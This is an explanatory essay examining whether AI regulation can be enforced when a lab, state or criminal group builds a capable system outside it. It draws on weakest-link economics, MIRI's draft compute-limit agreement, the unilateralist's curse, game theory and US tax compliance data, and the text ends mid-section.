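# Can AI regulation be enforced once a capable system is built outside it?

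## The argument, and what it means for a system to be outside the rules

AI regulation consists of the laws and international agreements that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it so far deals with use, in fields such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. More recently, lawmakers have turned to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York have laws, in effect since 2026, that impose transparency and safety duties on frontier developers. There is much less regulation between countries. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals to control AI through its computing hardware are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. A regulatory regime is a set of rules on AI together with the bodies that check and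 enforce them. An outside system is a capable AI system whose building or use the regime does not control in practice.

Many people doubt that any regime can work against the most dangerous systems, even if it is well drafted and diligently enforced. Even if nearly every government signs up, nearly every company obeys and the inspectors are competent, one laboratory, state or criminal group could stay outside. If its system can do irreversible harm across borders, everyone else's restraint achieves nothing. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the result for everyone depends on the least careful participant. The people best placed to respond to the outside system will also have fallen behind, because they followed the rules and stopped improving their own.

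Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will break the rules or escape them.
2. That actor can build a capable system.
3. The authorities will not find the project in time.
4. If they do find it, they cannot stop it.
5. One such system does decisive harm, or makes others abandon the rules.

The argument fails if outsiders cannot build anything capable, if the authorities reliably find and stop them, or if society can absorb the damage from one system. For one actor that has decided to break the rules, let *b* be the chance that it can build the system, *d* the chance that the authorities find the project in time, *s* the chance that they then stop it, and *h* the chance that the finished system does decisive harm or brings down the regulatory regime. The risk from that actor is *b* × (1 − *ds*) × *h*. With invented values of 0.5 for *b* and *h* and 0.7 for *d* and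 *s*, the risk is about 13 per cent. If *d* rises to 0.95 but *s* falls to 0.2, the risk rises to about 20 per cent, because better detection helps little when the authorities cannot act on what they find. The total risk also grows with the number of actors who try.

Even if every step in the argument holds, it proves only that a regulatory regime cannot guarantee safety, which is less than people often conclude from it. Deciding whether the regime is worth having requires comparing it with a world that lacks it, where the same outsider exists and everyone else is building too. A regime that delays a dangerous system by ten years has achieved something, unless the restraint makes the eventual outcome worse. Some critics claim that it does, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

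### Who has made the argument, and who rejects it

The argument predates today's chatbots. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. They wrote that a workable proposal had to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps "nearly all", were either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. Regulation therefore had to be global, they argued, because one nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. They expected AGI to give a large economic and military advantage to the country that developed it first, so restraint by one country might make others hurry. They also thought AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. The economist James Miller, whom they cite, suggested that the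 ease of cheating could lead most nations to violate a treaty.

Yet Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation". They noted that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even modest surveillance might detect, and that many technologies have come under international regulation despite great difficulties. They also considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. They took most of the argument seriously and still thought regulation worth attempting, which is consistent, since an attempt that may fail can still be worth making.

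The claim that restraint backfires appears in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper by Broughel for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The paper warned that pauses or bans might slow well-intentioned firms and give an advantage to rogue states such as North Korea, or to terrorists and hackers. But Broughel acknowledged that prevention might lower existential risk instead of raising it, and said policymakers would have to weigh the two possibilities.

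Steven Koonin, a physicist and former Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy, makes a fuller case in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that rules on the domestic use of AI are feasible and already under way, but sees three obstacles to restraining development at the frontier. First, nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and fissile material, but he thinks AI leaves inspectors nothing comparable to look for. Second, states comply with agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and defect when it requires more, and AI promises military as well as economic power. Third, restraint would deny people better diagnostics, drugs and harvests, so no government could sustain it for long. Even domestic supervisors have little power over a laboratory, because it could relocate or publish its models if it found supervision intolerable.

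Koonin's first obstacle is overstated. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account will suffice for a determined actor. That is roughly true of someone who wants to run or adapt an existing model, but training a new frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which do leave traces. His point about self-interest is stronger, and it holds even if no single outside system is decisive. If the rivals who matter most evade the rules, the rules mainly burden their competitors. He would still oblige frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a designated government body. He would also spend on defences, keep the United States in the lead and seek narrow agreements on matters such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons.

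Governments and companies now divide along similar lines. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for global safety standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that President Trump had said in a speech the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and had pointed to its lead over China. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that at the Council the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure, while the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards.

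The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a national bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and punish some violators with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

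The argument applies to a national law of this kind, as some of the people who most want a ban acknowledge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next-closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and they conclude that a halt must extend to all countries.

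### What a rule can take hold of

A modern AI system gets its behaviour from training, rather than from programmers writing it line by line. Computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and copying the file takes seconds. Much of the disagreement about enforcement arises because building a frontier model is a large industrial undertaking, while the finished model can fit on a few disks.

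Compute is the processing power used to train or run a system. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Policy papers often use Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as a reference. It performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in a standard number format. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, working in a faster format at half their peak speed, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in about twelve days. Anyone who knows where the large clusters of chips are can therefore tell roughly who could carry out a large training run.

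A compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies, is a proxy for the capability regulators care about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. The proxy becomes less reliable over time because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, by a factor of about three each year according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that pace, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than 4 × 10²² FLOP three years later.

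Rules can attach to a developer, to a chip or to a market. Rules on developers, such as licences, reporting duties and criminal penalties, depend on jurisdiction. Koonin compares AI laboratories with banks, which submit to supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. AI laboratories have no such dependence. Chips are harder to move out of regulators' reach. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the process requires, so a few governments can watch or block most of the supply. A market rule sets conditions for selling or offering a system in a territory, wherever its developer is based, so its force depends on how much the developer wants to do business there. The EU's AI Act works largely in this way and is backed by fines.

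### Six ways of being outside

An outside system can often be built without breaking any law, though the term "rogue actors" suggests otherwise. A state that has not joined an agreement, called a non-party, violates nothing by building what the members have forbidden. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Members of an agreement can put pressure on a non-party or deny it chips, but they have no right to inspect it.

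A covert violator is bound by the rules but secretly breaks them. The main difficulty is hidden capacity, meaning AI chips that the enforcing body does not know about or cannot locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show. Even without proof, suspicion of hidden chips does damage. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, whatever the other has declared.

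Other systems are outside the rules because the rules exempt them. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army, for example, can lawfully run a system that a company could not. MIRI's draft agreement does not exempt militaries, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. Such concessions make an agreement easier to sign, but they apply where states have the strongest motive to go further than they admit.

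A system trained with less compute than the threshold is also lawful. Such a system may be harmless today, but as training methods improve, the same amount of compute yields a more capable model, so a later system can be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Developers can also stay under the threshold deliberately by splitting a large training job among many clusters, each too small for the rules to cover.

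Rules that take effect when a system is sold or released do not cover systems that developers keep for internal use. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, or lose control of it, without putting it on the market. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, which would not cover internal use, but its pause applies to development itself.

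The last way a system can end up outside the rules is for someone to obtain a copy of its weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and a later rule can't undo that. Unpublished weights can be stolen. In either case, whoever has the copy has skipped the expensive training stage, where regulators can observe the most. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of models already in circulation, and they try only to prevent further large-scale training of them.

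Of the six, only the covert violator and the thief necessarily break a rule, and the remedy for them is detection and punishment. Exemptions, outdated thresholds and rules that apply only after a product launch are drafting failures, which lawmakers could fix if they had the will. Dealing with a non-party requires diplomacy or force.

### A regime drafted to meet the argument

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is a useful test case because Scher and colleagues accept the premise about decisive harm in its most extreme form. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they hold that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build it "even once". They then try to block each of the argument's other steps.

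A coalition led by the United States and China would run the regime. The two countries would form the initial Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would set definitions and coordinate inspections. Other states would have a reason to join, since only parties could own or operate AI chips in large numbers. Exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties would face a presumption of denial.

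Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere in the coalition. That limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²² FLOP, there would be no oversight. Models that predate the agreement could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

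To make these limits checkable, states would have 120 days to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would then show whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed. Because a cap on compute becomes less effective if methods keep improving, the draft also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful.

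The coalition would first respond to open defiance with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to action that disrupts or impedes the project. How much time it had would depend on the breakout time, the interval between an actor's decision to break the rules and its possession of the forbidden system. If states destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. As a political concession, Scher and colleagues leave both in place under supervision to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and accept that the coalition would have less warning.

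MIRI acknowledges that the numbers in its draft agreement are best guesses. It expects data centres of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, is unsure about those of 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100, yet the draft sets the limit at 16. The draft focuses on training because MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence simply by running. MIRI also warns that verification becomes harder, perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities grow before an agreement begins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that international schemes in general depend on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet made reliable enough for the purpose. MIRI's draft would use human inspectors on site until such mechanisms mature.

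Scher and colleagues name two kinds of actor who could defeat the agreement: countries outside it, and members with covert state-backed projects. They write that the measures against both may work, but that "it's hard to predict how successful they will be". They add that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to weigh the danger that it succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

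## Why a single violation might be enough

A rule that everyone must follow is more likely to be broken the more actors it covers and the longer it lasts. Suppose that each of *n* actors independently has the same probability *p* of breaking the rule in any one year. The probability that all of them comply for *t* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

If each of ten actors has a 1 per cent chance (*p*) of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach is about 10 per cent in one year and 63 per cent in ten. To keep the ten-year chance under 5 per cent, *p* must be about 0.05 per cent, or one breach per actor every two thousand years. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by observation, because ten such actors would together produce only about one breach every two centuries.

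If the authorities find and stop 90 per cent of attempts in time, successful breaches become ten times rarer and the earlier figure of 63 per cent falls to about 10 per cent. That requires finding about 95 per cent of projects and stopping about 95 per cent of those found. If we keep the invented value of 0.5 for both the chance that a violator can build a capable system and the chance that the system does decisive harm, the ten-year chance of disaster is about 2.5 per cent. Nobody has measured the real values.

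### Few actors, unequal actors and actors who copy one another

With three actors instead of ten, each still at 1 per cent a year, the ten-year chance of a breach is 26 per cent. The number of actors will probably grow, though, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If there are three capable actors in the first year and three more join every year after that, the ten-year chance rises to 81 per cent.

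Real actors also differ in how likely they are to break the rules. Suppose nine have a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent and one has a probability of 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent and the ten-year chance of a breach barely moves, to 65 per cent, but nearly all of the risk now comes from one actor. If the authorities made that actor harmless, the ten-year figure would drop to 9 per cent. If they made the other nine fully compliant instead, it would still be about 62 per cent. Inspectors who divided their effort evenly would therefore direct most of it at actors who add little to the risk.

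The assumption of independence can fail in two ways, with opposite effects. The ten actors might break the rules only because of a shared cause, such as a war, that makes all of them do so at once. The ten-year chance of a breach is then about 10 per cent, the same as for a single actor. Actors might also imitate each other, which does not change the chance of a first breach but makes a second more likely. If one breach raises the other nine actors' yearly probability from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of them follows within a year rises from 9 to 61 per cent. Actors who suspect each other of hiding chips may also become more likely to break the rules, even before anyone has cheated.

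### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of such a good may be the smallest or the largest contribution, rather than the sum of all contributions, as economists had usually assumed. If four districts of an island each build a stretch of sea wall, three to a height of three metres and one to a height of one, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the whole island has one metre of protection. The districts' efforts would add up if they were cutting pollution, and the most successful laboratory could supply them all if they were looking for a vaccine.

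The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, while inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, since one country that fails to eliminate it can undo the work of all the others. Smallpox shows that a weakest-link problem can be solved, but the campaign came close to failing. This was despite the fact that eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Some poor countries lacked the means to do their part, even if they were willing, and rich countries gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly obliged them to give.

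The pessimistic argument about AI leaves out that people have less reason to free-ride in weakest-link problems. A participant who contributes little to a common fund can hope that others make up the difference, but someone who leaves a gap in a sea wall gets flooded along with everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it.

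Other experiments are less encouraging. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, had volunteers contribute towards a target whose exact level they did not know. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could compensate for one low contributor. AI regulators face this kind of uncertainty, since they do not know at what level of capability the danger begins. Laboratory volunteers also all want the good they are paying for, whereas a developer may not believe the danger is real or may think the reward is worth the risk.

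AI risk includes problems of all three kinds. Fraud, propaganda and job losses depend mostly on how much and how people use AI, so one outside system usually adds to the harm without determining the outcome. Research into making AI safe is closer to a best-effort good. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, put the technical problems of safe superintelligence in that class, alongside asteroid defence, because one country's solution could protect everyone. Developers would still have to adopt the solution. AI Impacts also feared that a government might seize the benefits of superintelligence for itself. It classed protection against that as mutual restraint, another of Barrett's categories, which covers goods that exist only as long as countries refrain from doing something. Nuclear non-proliferation is in the same category, and Barrett rates enforcement there as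 difficult.

Criminal misuse fits the weakest-link rule most closely. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen will choose the least guarded model that is capable enough. Strict safeguards at nine developers do little to stop that person if a tenth publishes the weights of a comparable model.

As in a weakest-link problem, a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophic accident, but every laboratory's precautions reduce the chance of one. If each laboratory has a small chance of causing the accident, the overall chance is close to the sum of the separate chances. A careful laboratory that cuts its own risk by one percentage point therefore helps about as much as a careless one that does the same. Restraint by laboratories that obey the rules is still worthwhile when another laboratory breaks them. It becomes pointless only if the violator is nearly certain to cause a disaster,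 which is a much stronger claim than that it might cause one.

### Well-meaning rule-breakers

An actor can go against the rest of a group without being selfish or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can act alone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates the value of doing so with random error. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, even if the average estimate is accurate. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

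Suppose that five laboratories are each deciding whether to publish a harmful model, whose true value to the world is −1. Their errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory wrongly judges the release to be beneficial if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent. With ten laboratories it is about 82 per cent. This is the same formula as for breaches, but applied to honest error instead of disobedience.

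Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues believe that four governments already knew how the bomb worked and that each had decided to keep it secret.

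*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to frontier AI companies. Even if every firm were purely altruistic, the chance that at least one would take a harmful step would rise with the number of firms. Real firms also have a commercial incentive to cut corners while competitors bear most of the losses from a disaster.

The proposed remedy is for each actor to become more reluctant to act alone. An actor can share its evidence with the others, or ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it to be a mistake. In one version of the model, the estimate that justifies going ahead rises from 0.54 with two actors to 1 with four. Actors can also leave the decision to an institution. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even an arbitrary rule, under which only the tallest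 person able to act may decide, does nearly as well as the sophisticated calculation. A licensing body could make the decision for AI, with better judgement than an arbitrary rule. Conscientious developers might accept its decision without much threat of punishment, but the remedy does nothing about people who do not care about the common good.

The curse also affects the people who write the rules. An agreement that needs every party's consent fails if one of them misjudges it. Bostrom and his co-authors give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. If ten states each have an independent 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all ten ratify is only 35 per cent. A regulatory regime that requires universal membership may therefore never take effect.

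*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues themselves say that it helps when many actors can take a beneficial step, because one over-cautious actor can't block it. The curse is therefore a reason to decide collectively on steps that might do great harm and can't be reversed, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but not a reason to subject all AI research to collective approval.

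### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) compares technological invention in general to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or removed the materials, and a few people would have wanted to cause such explosions.

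Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve the most serious problems of cooperation between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means a loss at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

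The danger of a technology depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm it can do. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen capable of killing billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. AI could move from the first case towards the second as the weights of capable models spread.

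Reducing the number of would-be attackers might help surprisingly little. In the earlier example, halving the yearly probability of a breach from 1 to 0.5 per cent cuts the ten-year risk from 63 to 39 per cent. But Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who would use a black ball might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands, and for most thresholds in that range, halving the number of attackers would make no difference, because either half of them would still be enough or all of them together would have been too few.

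His general remedy has two parts. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software checking the recordings for suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to compel states. If one person could cause a pandemic that kills billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unsupervised. He adds that neither could be built in the days or hours a sudden discovery might allow.

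Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether the remedy's benefits outweigh its dangers. Mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow an alternative to emerge. The danger also grows with time. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a tyrant taking control of such a system, the chance over a century would be about 39 per cent.

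The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Not every dangerous technology would require total surveillance, either. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. As long as dangerous AI depends on large clusters of scarce chips, regulators can monitor the chips without monitoring most people. The argument for monitoring everyone starts to apply once a dangerous system can run on ordinary equipment.

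### When restraint is stable

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but an actor's willingness to break the rules depends on what it expects others to do. The table shows invented payoffs for one laboratory when it and its rival can each hold back or press ahead.

| The laboratory | Its rival | Payoff in a defection problem | Payoff in an assurance problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
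| presses ahead | holds back | 4 | 2 |
| holds back | presses ahead | 0 | 0 |
| presses ahead | presses ahead | 1 | 1 |

In a defection problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does. So both press ahead and get a payoff of 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back is unstable because each side gains by breaking it.

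In an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt, the laboratory prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. Universal restraint and a race are both stable once everyone expects them. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice if the laboratory thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If there are nine rivals and any one of them can spoil the result, it must be about 93 per cent sure that each will hold back. Laboratories that do not trust one another enough can therefore end up in a race that none of them wants.

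In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development is a defection problem if each developer gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. Dasdan proved that a race is then the only stable outcome of a single round. If the rounds repeat, mutual restraint can also be stable. Suppose each laboratory holds back until its rival presses ahead, and then presses ahead in every later round. With the payoffs in the table, a laboratory that presses ahead first gains one point in that round and loses two in every later one. Holding back is at least as good if the laboratory values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The threat of retaliation works only if there is a next round, and a laboratory that expects its first success to be decisive has no reason to fear retaliation.

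Recent statements from the laboratories seem to describe an assurance problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

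Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the other model, the prisoner's dilemma, but the public statements don't show which model is right. In both columns of the table, a laboratory is better off when its rival holds back, so even one that intended to cheat would call for general restraint. The models differ on whether a laboratory would still hold back if it were certain that everyone else had stopped. Koonin's view that states defect once compliance becomes burdensome implies that governments, at least, would not hold back.

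### What "reliably enforced" has to mean

If one outside system is almost certain to be decisive, enforcement has to be close to perfect. If ten actors each have a 1 per cent chance of trying to build one in any year, the authorities must stop about 95 per cent of attempts to keep the ten-year chance of a breach under 5 per cent. With a hundred actors, they must stop about 99.5 per cent. Even then the regime cannot last indefinitely, since a 5 per cent chance of a breach each decade adds up to a 50 per cent chance over about 135 years. It has to hold until a breach becomes survivable, for example through better defences or a dependable way of building safe systems.

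Rules against harms that depend on everyone's total effort need much less strict enforcement. A rule that 90 per cent of users obey can prevent most of the damage, provided that the remaining 10 per cent are not the worst offenders. To prevent misuse of published weights, every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model has to comply before publication, so the average level of compliance matters little. Preventing harm from honest misjudgement mainly requires a body whose decisions developers accept as final.

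In an assurance problem, enforcement is reliable if inspection can convince each party that the others are complying, and heavy penalties may be unnecessary. In a defection problem, inspection is not enough, and the penalty for cheating must outweigh the gain. Barrett notes that a threat of punishment deters only if it is both severe and credible, but severe punishments are less credible because they also hurt the countries that impose them. A state that expects a system built outside the regulation to give it decisive military power might accept almost any economic penalty to get that power.

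## How well ordinary laws are obeyed, and by whom

A country can enforce its laws with police, inspectors, courts and prisons, and nobody can escape a law by declining to sign it. An international agreement on AI would have weaker means of enforcement. So if any rules are obeyed by almost everyone, some domestic laws should be among them.

### Why people obey

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. In the simplest version, an actor complies when the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of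 conviction deters more than raising the punishment.

Suppose an AI developer has a yearly turnover of $10 billion and the law caps fines at 5 per cent of turnover, or $500 million. The developer expects to gain $4 billion by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model months before its rivals. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $250 million. Even if it were certain to get caught, it would gain $3.5 billion after paying the fine, so better detection alone would not deter it. To deter it, the cap would have to be at least 40 per cent of turnover if it were certain to get caught, and at least 80 per cent if the chance were 50 per cent.

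A fine cannot take more than a company has, so a start-up with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million. A regulator could instead take away the developer's gain by ordering it to withdraw the model, or lawmakers could make executives liable to prison.

Fear of punishment leaves much of people's obedience to the law unexplained. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler described interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom he questioned again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported obeying the law more, and their views on legitimacy depended largely on whether the authorities had treated them fairly. The risk of getting caught had less influence than deterrence theory suggests.

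These were people's own accounts of mostly petty offences, which differ considerably from a company's decision about whether to give up $4 billion. Legitimacy also improves compliance on average, but in a weakest-link problem the outcome depends on whoever is least persuaded. Still, if most developers thought a regime was fair, regulators would have fewer potential violators to watch.

Some people break the law without choosing to. Taxpayers fall short "whether intentionally or inadvertently", according to the US Government Accountability Office, and others know what they owe but cannot pay it. An AI developer could similarly miscount its training compute or fail to notice a dangerous capability. Heavier penalties might make it check more carefully, but it could still miss a capability for which no test exists.

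### Tax, the best-measured case

Governments have spent decades measuring how much tax they fail to collect. The tax gap is the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. In its latest estimate, published in October 2024, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS 2024) put the gap for tax year 2022 at $696 billion, which means that taxpayers paid about 85 per cent of what they owed on time. The IRS expected late payments and enforcement to bring in another $90 billion and raise the share to 86.9 per cent. Collection after the deadline therefore adds only about two percentage points, although the threat of enforcement presumably accounts for some of the 85 per cent paid on time.

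Tax compliance varies widely with the kind of income. Taxpayers report wages and salaries with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. They misreport about 55 per cent of income on which the IRS gets little or no information from anyone else, such as some rents, farm income and earnings from one-person businesses. This income accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion that the Treasury loses because individuals understate their income tax, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, an analysis by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a think tank.

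Employers deduct tax from wages and send the IRS a record of the amount paid. A worker who understated their wages would contradict that record, and would have little to gain because the tax has already been deducted. People with rental income face much the same courts and penalties, so the difference in compliance probably has more to do with how much income the IRS can see than with honesty. Some people who want to evade tax may also choose work that pays in cash. For AI, chip makers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers could similarly report their largest customers, whatever those customers declare.

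The estimates rest mainly on random audits, in which IRS examiners go through a sample of tax returns and work out what each person should have declared. Because examiners miss things, statisticians compare them with one another, assume that the best ones find everything, and calculate what the sample would have shown if all had been equally good. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues report in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2025) that random audits for 2006–2013 found 4 per cent of true income unreported, whereas official estimates with this correction put the share at 11 per cent.

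The 2022 figure is also partly an extrapolation. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that there were no audit results for that year yet, so statisticians applied compliance rates from 2014–2016 to the amounts people reported in 2022. For large companies they used rates from audits of 2005–2011. The IRS announced that compliance had held steady, but its method assumed this for most of the gap. The longer record is better evidence of stability. According to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, taxpayers have initially paid between 82 and 85 per cent of what they owe since 2001.

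An update was due in autumn 2025, but the IRS had still not released it by September 2026 (Bell, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, 2026). That month, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated losses from wilful fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of all tax owed. That range includes business deliberately hidden from the government, some of which the tax gap omits. Even the top of the range is less than half of the $696 billion tax gap, so a large part of the gap must come from other causes, such as mistakes and unpaid bills.

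### Evasion by the wealthy

In random audits, the richest Americans appear to underreport the smallest share of their income. In the audits that Guyton and colleagues studied, which covered about 105,000 taxpayers, examiners found 4 to 5 per cent of income unreported across most of the population, but 0.6 per cent among the top 0.01 per cent of earners.

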